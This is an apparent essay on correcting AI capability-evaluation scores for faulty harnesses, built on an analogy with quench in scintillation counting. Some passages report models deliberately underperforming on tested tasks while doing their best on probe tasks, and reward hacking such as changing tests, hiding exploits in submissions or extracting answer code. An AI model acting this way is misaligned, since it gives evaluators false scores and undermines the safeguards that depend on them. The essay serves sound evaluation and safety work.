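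There is some evidence that rewarding correct final answers, a common type of training, mostly elicits capability that a model already has. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 models trained this way with the models they started from. Yang counted a physics or mathematics problem as newly within reach only if the original model had finished eight attempts at it and got all eight wrong. After Yang allowed for problems that only the original model solved, these gains were at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four problem sets. The rest of the improvement came from the trained models finishing within the token budget and being right more often. However, eight attempts is not many, and other kinds of training may add more. Li and Liu point out that worked examples from a stronger source can teach a model answers it would never have produced by itself.

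For a decision about misuse, it often matters little whether a model had an ability from the start or gained it later. If a user can add the ability with a public tool and an afternoon of fine-tuning, the danger is the same. But the corrected score then describes the model with that help, and the evaluator has to say so.

### One reading for many kinds of loss

An external standard works because quenchers mostly have the same effect of reducing the light detected. Even so, colour and chemical quench can give different efficiencies at the same quench reading. Faults in an evaluation harness have much less in common, and they can also interact.

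In the earlier example of a faulty harness, a third of all tool requests fail and every attempt stops after 100 steps. A model could finish an 80-step task with either fault alone, but not with both. The efficiency on this task is 1 for each fault measured separately, so multiplying the two gives 1, but the efficiency with both faults present is zero.

The same fault also has a larger effect on some tasks than on others. With budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the original models in Yang's study finished 12% to 65% of their attempts at physics problems, depending on the model and the budget. On MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, they finished 56% to 90%. A correction calibrated on the mathematics problems would be much too small for the physics problems.

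A reference model can mislead even when the new model was trained directly from it. Yang set a budget of 2,000 tokens and tested both Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B and the model it was trained from. The older model finished 98% of its attempts, so an evaluator who used it as a reference would have thought the budget was large enough. But the trained model, which writes longer answers, finished only 65%. Similarly, AISI found that newer models usually gain more from large budgets. Harding and Sharadin conclude more generally that identical conditions can hold different models back by different amounts, so a fair comparison gives each model the conditions that suit it best.

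Evaluators can reduce the problem by measuring the indicator on the new model itself. For a token budget this is easy, because the logs show which attempts ran out. Yang splits the score into two parts:

**score = share of attempts finished × share of finished attempts that are right**

If a model finishes half of its attempts within the limit and gets 80% of those right, it scores 40%. Dividing by the share finished would give 80%, but this assumes that the unfinished attempts would have gone as well as the others, and they are usually on harder problems. If only half of them would have succeeded, the score without a limit would be 65%. The efficiency would then be 40% divided by 65%, or 0.62, rather than 0.50, and the evaluator could not work this out from the share finished.

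Yang's results show that extra tokens can close all or only part of the gap between the original and trained models. Yang selected physics and mathematics problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher than the originals at a small token budget, then gave the originals 64,000 tokens. On the problems selected at 4,000 tokens, the originals rose from 44% to 80%, above the trained models' 68% at the small budget. On those selected at 8,000 tokens, the originals rose from 38% to 59%, which closed most of the gap but left them below the trained models' 65%.

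A single indicator can give the efficiency only for one kind of fault, one kind of task, and models that respond much like the reference models. When a harness has several faults, evaluators should reproduce all of them together in the reference runs instead of combining separate corrections. Even then, the models that most need a safety evaluation are often stronger than any reference model, so they fall outside the range of the calibration curve.

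### Scores of zero

The most quenched vial in the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee series still gave about 640 CPM, and a laboratory can measure that rate precisely by counting for longer. An evaluation, however, may produce no successes. The corrected score is then zero no matter how bad the harness is, because dividing zero by an efficiency gives zero.

Evaluators can correct the upper limit on a model's success rate. A model with success rate p in a given harness has a (1 − p)⁵⁰ chance of failing all of 50 independent tasks. This chance is 5% when p is about 6%, so 0 successes in 50 tasks gives a 95% upper limit of about 6%. If the harness loses half of all successes, the limit for a good harness is about 12%. The table shows the limit for other harness efficiencies, and how many tasks the model would have to fail, with no successes, before evaluators could put its success rate in a good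 harness below 5%.

| Efficiency of the harness | Upper limit after 0 of 50 | Failures needed to show a rate below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 59 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 119 |
| 0.1 | 58% | 598 |
| 0.05 | None (over 100%) | 1,197 |
| 0 | None | No number is enough |

The last row applies when a missing tool blocks every attempt. If all the tasks require a web browser and the harness has none, the model will fail every task, whether there are 50 or 1,000, just as a scintillation counter detects no light from a vial wrapped in black paper. No correction can recover the model's capability from these results, but a probe task that uses the browser would show that the evaluation was invalid.

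A missing tool often blocks only some tasks. Suppose 20 of the 50 tasks need a browser the model lacks, and the model passes 15 of the other 30. Its score is 30%. Multiplying that by an average correction would be a mistake, because the model passed 50% of the tasks it could attempt and the evaluation gives no information about the other 20. Its score with a browser could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, even before allowing for chance.

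The prompt can also produce a measured rate of zero for something a model can do. In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) asked GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for short stories and practical advice. None of the 300 replies solved its problem through supernatural help, unexplained coincidence or anything similar (95% interval 0% to 1.2%). But when Shigemura asked directly for examples of such solutions, the models provided them in 80% to 87% of trials.

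Listing miracles is a different task from putting one in a story, and Shigemura was the only judge of the replies, so this is better evidence about what the models tend to write than about a lost ability. It still shows that a narrow interval can mean little, because the interval accounts for chance in the 300 replies but not for the possibility that another prompt would get a completely different result.

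A score of zero also doesn't show whether success is rare or impossible. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates tasks on which a model's chance of success is effectively zero from those it can solve reliably within a computing budget. But a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt will fail 50 times in a row about 60% of the time. *The Master Key Hypothesis* similarly distinguishes latent abilities, which prompting or a change to the model's internal activity can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. Donoway and colleagues note that the two can look identical in the model's behavior before any training.

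Correcting the upper limit is worthwhile when the evaluators know the efficiency and it isn't very low. Otherwise they need a better harness, just as the teachers of Nim the chimpanzee had to try sign language before they could learn anything about his capacity for language from his failure to speak.

### Models that react to being tested

Tritium decays at the same rate whether or not it is being measured, but a language model can detect signs that a prompt is a test, and its behaviour may change as a result. Its style changed in this way in the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues.

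Ahmed and colleagues studied the effects of wording, not deliberate underperformance, in which a model does worse than it can because the low score serves some purpose. The harness does not cause that loss. The purpose could come from an instruction, from training meant to produce low scores, or from a goal the model acquired accidentally in training.

A model that deliberately underperforms on the tasks being measured, but not on the probe tasks, would defeat every part of the correction. Suppose a model could pass 60% of a set of hacking tasks but deliberately passes only 20%, while doing its best on the probes. The probes show a nearly perfect harness, and the reference models lose nothing in it either, so the correction is close to zero. The evaluators report about 20%, and they are more confident in that figure than if they had never checked for quench.

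Anything in the liquid that dims the sample's flashes also dims those from the gamma source. But a model can perform differently on two tasks whenever it can tell them apart, and a probe task for hacking has to be easy and harmless enough that it may well look different from the hacking tasks in the evaluation.

Harding and Sharadin's requirement that the model be "trying" helps somewhat. Under their procedure, evaluators discard outputs not directed at the task and judge the model on the rest. This works for open refusals like those of AISI's model B4. A plausible wrong answer is harder to classify, because a deliberate error can look exactly like an honest mistake.

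Harding and Sharadin also discuss a model trained so thoroughly against some harmful act that no prompt could make it attempt the act. Such a model might still succeed if it tried, though it seems natural to say that it has lost the ability. For a safety evaluation, I think the more useful question is whether someone could undo the training. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that even ordinary fine-tuning easily undoes one common kind of safety training.

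Ahmed and colleagues recommend neutral wording, or running the same tasks in both test-like and everyday wording, but these are only partial checks. If the scores differ, the model is reacting to something in the prompt, but if they agree, the model may still have recognised the test from the tasks themselves. Fine-tuning is another partial check, though its success with password-locked models may not carry over to other models.

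This assumption therefore fails outright, and no efficiency factor can replace it. Any corrected score depends on the model not deliberately holding back, and the evidence for that must come from outside the correction.

### Scores that are too high

Quench isn't the only source of error in a counter. Background radiation and chemiluminescence both add counts that have nothing to do with the sample. A laboratory deals with background by measuring a blank, a similar vial with no added radioactivity, and subtracting its count before dividing by the efficiency. An evaluation needs the same two steps, because some of its successes are false:

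**measured score = efficiency × best-elicited score + false successes**

Suppose a model scores 40% in a harness with an efficiency of 0.5. Dividing the score by the efficiency gives 80%. But if 10 of the 40 points are false successes, the division doubles them along with the real ones, and the correct figure is 30 / 0.5, or 60%.

False successes can come from contamination, where the test questions and their answers were in the training data. Harding and Sharadin cite a study by Kıcıman and colleagues which found that GPT-4 had memorised most of a well-known set of cause-and-effect questions. They compare this to a man who can tell real Ming vases from forgeries only because he has seen these particular vases before, with their labels. Answers can also leak during the test, as when the models in Liu and Han's early runs downloaded the official fixes. In reward hacking, a model satisfies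 the scoring rule without doing the task, for example by changing the tests that check its work.

Millière and Rathkopf use two students to illustrate how a test can err in either direction. One passes by cheating without knowing the subject, while the other knows it but fails from nerves. They argue that AI researchers are alert to the cheat but tend to forget the nervous student. Evaluators who correct for under-elicitation could easily make the opposite mistake and forget the cheat.

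Better elicitation can increase both real success and success by cheating. A larger budget gives a model more time to solve the task, but also more time to find a flaw in the scoring. Web access lets it read documentation and sometimes find the answer. Because the best-elicited score is the highest one found, it is more likely to come from a harness that makes cheating easy.

Picking the highest score also favours lucky runs. Suppose an evaluator tries ten equally good harnesses and chance typically moves each score by 2 points. The highest of the ten will on average be about 3 points too high. Yang found the same effect among individual problems. The reward-trained model alone had solved 144 physics problems, but only 3.5% of these successes (about five) held up when Yang reran the problems or read the solutions. Rerunning the winning harness on the same tasks and using only the new score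 removes this particular bias.

The closest equivalent of a blank for cheating that I can suggest is a set of tasks that no one can pass honestly, for instance because two requirements contradict each other. If a model passes 5 of 50 such tasks, its rate of false successes on them is 10%. This is cruder than a laboratory blank, because a model may be more likely to cheat when a task is impossible than when it can do the work. Subtracting this rate from the model's score on ordinary tasks would therefore probably remove too much.

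Detecting memorised answers requires a different test. Following Harding and Sharadin, evaluators can change a question so that its correct answer changes, then check whether the model still gives the old one. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that it is hard to know how much rewording is enough to rule out memory.

If evaluators can't estimate the false successes at all, I think they should leave the score uncorrected, even for a safety decision, where raising it might seem cautious. Raising it would penalise models in proportion to how much they cheat or remember, which may have little to do with how dangerous they are.

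## Reporting a corrected score and deciding with it

A laboratory that can bleach a coloured sample often does so before relying on a quench curve. An evaluator has the same reason to repair a harness before correcting a score, because a rerun in a working harness measures the model itself, while a correction depends partly on how other models behaved. An evaluator who can neither rerun the test nor correct the score can report a range or give no estimate.

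### Repair, correct, give a range or decline

Repair is the right choice when the evaluators know what the fault is, can fix it, still have access to the model and have the resources for another run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process. Staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set, then launch six runs of each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all. This takes a day in theory but at least one to two weeks in practice, because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing and staff have to restart some of the runs.

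Reruns can also inflate a score. Suppose a model has an even chance of passing each of 100 tasks. It passes about 50 on the first run. If the evaluator reruns only the failures, the model passes about 25 more, and its score rises to about 75% even if the repair did nothing. The evaluator should rerun every attempt that the fault affected, including the successful ones, and use only the new results.

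If a rerun is impossible or too expensive, a correction is justified only when the indicator reading is within the calibrated range and the odds of success fell by about the same factor for the weaker and stronger reference models. Evaluators must also have removed false successes and still have enough real ones, since no factor can correct a score of zero. Even then, a very large correction is suspect because most of the corrected score would come from the reference models.

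A range is better when the result depends on a choice the data can't settle. METR (2026) faced such a choice when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested in its ReAct harness, a simple scaffold. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The measurement depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating attempts. METR also believes the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

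Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 20. Counting the cheats as failures gives 60%. Leaving those tasks out gives 60 of 80, or 75%, which assumes the model would have done as well on them as on the others. Counting them as successes gives 80%, which is right only if the model could have solved them all honestly. The evaluator can publish "60% to 80%" and explain the assumption behind each end. Running more tasks would not narrow this range.

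Whether a wide interval is useful depends on the decision. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, because the test had few very long tasks and many of the figures for how long those tasks take humans were guesses. But if a safeguard is required at a time horizon of 4 hours, the interval is enough to require it, since even the lower bound is above 4 hours, whereas a threshold of 24 hours falls inside the interval and leaves the question open.

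An evaluator should not give an estimate when the indicator reading is far outside the calibrated range, when the harness lacked a tool that most tasks need, or when nobody can tell how many successes were false. METR warns that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and its policy is to publish a time horizon once it has an estimate it is confident in. Anyone making a safety decision should treat a missing estimate as missing evidence, not as a low score.

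### What to publish

Readers should be able to undo the correction and apply their own, so they need the raw score, the harness and token budget, the indicator readings, the calibration and its range, the corrected score with its uncertainty, and any known losses that the correction leaves out. METR's 2024 guidelines add a written explanation of why the model failed in each test run that scored below the maximum, and a list of warning signs with the evaluators' response to each.

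In the invented example below, an evaluator tested a model on 200 hacking tasks in September 2026. Two months later, staff found that the harness had dropped some of the model's tool requests. By then the developer had withdrawn the model, so the staff could not repeat the test.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 62 of 200 tasks (31%), one attempt each |
| False successes | 4, after a review of all 62 successful transcripts; 58 of 200 (29%) remain |
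| Harness and budget | Command line, Python and file editor, version 3.2; 5 million tokens per attempt |
| Indicator readings | Probe reading of 92, where a good harness gives 100; 18 attempts reached the token budget |
| Calibration | Two reference models with best-elicited scores of 30% and 60%, on the same tasks and budget; probe readings from 85 to 100 |
| Odds factor at a reading of 92 | 1.6 for the weaker reference model and 2.0 for the stronger; average 1.8 |
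| Corrected score | 42% (95% interval 29% to 57%), for the same harness and budget without the fault |
| Losses left uncorrected | Most of the loss from the token budget, which only 2 and 3 attempts by the reference models reached; any deliberate underperformance |

To correct the score, we multiply the odds of 29/71, or 0.41, by 1.8. This gives odds of 0.735, which is a score of 42%. The interval combines three standard errors in log-odds: 0.16 for the model's own 200 tasks, 0.15 for the reference scores, and 0.20 to allow for the chance that this model reacted differently to the fault. Added in quadrature, they give about 0.30. The 0.20 is a judgement, so a real report would have to justify it.

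If the model had solved all 18 tasks on which it reached the token budget, its raw score would have been 9 points higher. The report should include this upper bound even though the evaluator doesn't know how many of the 18 the model would have solved with more tokens.

If the evaluation reports a time horizon instead of a score, the same odds factor can have a much larger effect. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the horizon comes from a curve with two parameters for each model: the 50% time horizon h, and a slope β that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula implies that the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β. If a fault divides the odds on every task by the same factor F, then

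**corrected horizon = measured horizon × F^(1/β)**

With a measured horizon of 4 hours and a factor of 1.8, the corrected horizon is 7.2 hours if β is 1 and almost 11 hours if β is 0.6. The formula does not apply to a small token budget, because that removes a larger share of a model's successes on long tasks than on short ones.

The report should also identify the version of the analysis. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, and some recent models' 50% horizons fell by as much as 20% even though their transcripts had not changed.

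### Errors that matter for a threshold but not for a trend

A calibration error can be harmless for one use of a score and serious for another. METR's time horizons depend on how long people take to do each task, and its analysis treats those times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, which widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

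The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense, because multiplying every horizon by a constant doesn't affect the doubling time. If three successive models have horizons of 2, 4 and 8 hours, multiplying them by 2.3 gives 4.6, 9.2 and 18.4 hours, and the horizon still doubles each time. But if a safeguard is required at a horizon of 10 hours, the third model now needs it. A laboratory has the same problem with mislabelled standards, which leave the ratio between two samples unchanged but can put both on the wrong side of a legal limit.

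Finding out which of two models is better may not require a correction, provided the harness affects both equally, but comparing a model with a fixed threshold requires both the correction and its uncertainty.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A model that solves a task without cheating has shown that it can, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. Security measures must cover at least what a model has demonstrated, and the evaluation does not show how much more they need to cover.

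The main example is GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The model at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. With a new harness from Project Naptime, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. The first harness had an efficiency of about 7% relative to the later single-attempt score.

A quench curve would not have revealed this loss, because evaluators would have calibrated it against the best harness they knew. If that was the original harness, its efficiency would have been 1 by definition, and the corrected score would still have been 5%. Correcting to a best-elicited score recovers what a faulty harness loses compared with a known good one. It can't include improvements that nobody has found yet, so a corrected score is not an upper bound on what the model could do.

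Barnett and Thiergart argue that no amount of extra testing can establish an upper bound under current methods, because we have no principled way to tell when elicitation is as good as it can be. That seems right for a bound that covers all possible harnesses, but some decisions only require a bound on what particular people could do with the model in a particular period.

### What people could do and what the model might do

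Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper bound on what people could get a model to do by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper bound on what the model might do by itself if something in deployment triggers dangerous behaviour that the tests did not trigger.

A developer uses a red team, a group that plays the attackers, to bound what people could do. The developer then compares the red team's labour and skill with the attackers'. In Redwood Research's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors has more people than the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists, and each contractor is probably more skilled. The red team can't match the whole open-source community, but it can read the same published research that the terrorists would use. The developer has to repeat the exercise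 as that research improves.

Barnett and Thiergart accept this argument in principle but doubt that current evaluations meet its conditions. Evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, and they lose much of their advantage if the model's weights are public or stolen. Evaluators might never match a well-resourced state, whose abilities are secret.

A corrected score can help here if its stated harness and budget match what an attacker could use. The specimen's do not, because its budget of 5 million tokens costs about $1 per attempt at the rate AISI paid (roughly $10 for 50 million), and almost any attacker could spend more. A reader worried about misuse should treat 42% as too low and ask for a run with a larger budget.

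A correction does much less to bound what a model might do on its own, where the main worry is that the model underperforms during the test but not afterwards. One of two remedies Redwood Research considers is to test a version trained to comply with every request. That training probably removes a general reluctance to do harmful things, because the reluctance would show up often during training, but it may not fix underperformance limited to a few strategically important tasks.

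The other remedy is to fine-tune the model on some dangerous tasks and test it on others. Suppose a developer has ten such tasks, puts five in each set, and colluding with other models ends up in the test set. A model that underperforms only on collusion would get no training to correct that. Human demonstrations may also be a poor guide to what the model can do. In the tests that Redwood Research cites, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as people did, so an agent trained to copy people might do worse than one using its own methods.

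The scores themselves can provide some evidence of underperformance. A model that underperforms on a few tasks may score visibly below the trend of earlier models, and if it underperforms on many, training has more chances to remove the behavior. Redwood Research thinks this makes underperformance harder to hide, except for abilities whose normal level nobody can predict, such as fooling a monitor that reads the model's internal activity.

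Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic because a misaligned system might use its abilities better than any evaluator could elicit them. Redwood Research instead treats how well elicitation works as a messy empirical question, to be argued for each model.

### What a safety margin adds

A correction estimates how much a completed test underestimated capability. A safety margin should cover what the correction doesn't, mainly the uncertainty of that estimate and improvements that people make later.

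Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves half of the tasks in the specimen. Adding a fixed margin of 15 points raises the model's score from 29% to 44%, so the developer adds no safeguards. But the corrected interval extends to 57%, and the chance that the score is above 50% is about 15%, even before counting the attempts that ran out of tokens. A developer who wants to be reasonably sure that the model is below the threshold before going without safeguards would have to add them.

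Now suppose another model scores 40% on the same tasks in a harness with no detectable loss. Adding the fixed margin raises its score to 55% and triggers the safeguards, although the upper end of the model's 95% interval is only 47%. The fixed margin therefore makes the well-tested model look more dangerous than the earlier one.

Later improvements need a separate allowance. If experience with older models suggests that new scaffolds multiply the odds by about 1.5 in six months, the upper end of the specimen's interval rises from 57% to about 66%. The expiry date of a score therefore matters. Redwood Research suggests repeating the evaluation at intervals, so that each result has to cover only a short period. Repeating it helps only while the weights are secure, because a developer can't add safeguards to a stolen copy.

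Evaluators must also avoid counting the same loss twice. If a developer chose its 15-point margin partly to allow for bad harnesses, it should reduce the margin before applying it to a corrected score. In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare that they believe their margin is sufficient, and suggests later checking the projection against what the model turned out to do. Choosing a margin from a record of such checks would be much better than picking a round number.

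Corrections and margins don't help much once a model passes nearly every task. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that tests hard enough to show what a model can't do are becoming more expensive. In 2024, many academics were shocked that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had cost about $100,000 to make. A newer test may need tasks that take experts days to complete, with at least two people attempting each one for comparison.

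### What evaluators and developers do now

METR relies on repair and review, and its procedure has no step that estimates how many successes the harness lost and adds them back. After the runs finish, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual inspection to look for reward hacking, and several people review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. These steps remove false successes and can reveal a token budget that was too small.

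METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes robustness checks and appendices on task difficulty and time-horizon diagnostics. Nguyen and Fithian had recommended in October that readers interpret time horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially as tests grow to include longer tasks. Such checks help readers judge how far to trust an estimate, but they do not correct it.

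Developers can also reduce the loss before the test begins. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex harness, access to the model's raw reasoning, and a version of the model described as "railfree". An outside evaluator would otherwise have to spend some of its limited time finding out how the model works best.

The European Union's code of practice also focuses on the harness. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the code requires elicitation to match what potential misusers could do, a requirement close to Redwood Research's human-bounding elicitation.

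Barnett and Thiergart found an explicit margin, or "safety buffer", in the first versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They thought that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and a later version of Anthropic's policy depended on the same idea without stating it. The buffer is the gap between a warning sign, such as a less dangerous precursor ability, and the dangerous ability itself. They object that the gap may be smaller than expected, or that both abilities may appear at once. Under-elicitation makes this worse, because if the harness fails to elicit the precursor, part of the buffer is gone before anyone notices.

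In 2025, three AI developers added safeguards without proof that their models were dangerous. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent with stronger protections because it could not rule out that they would help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude 4 Opus, and Google DeepMind to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, after the models showed improved knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such precautions protect against under-elicitation without measuring it, but they become burdensome if developers have the same doubt about every new model.

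An outside review can test the judgement that remains. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report and extensive non-public data on automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
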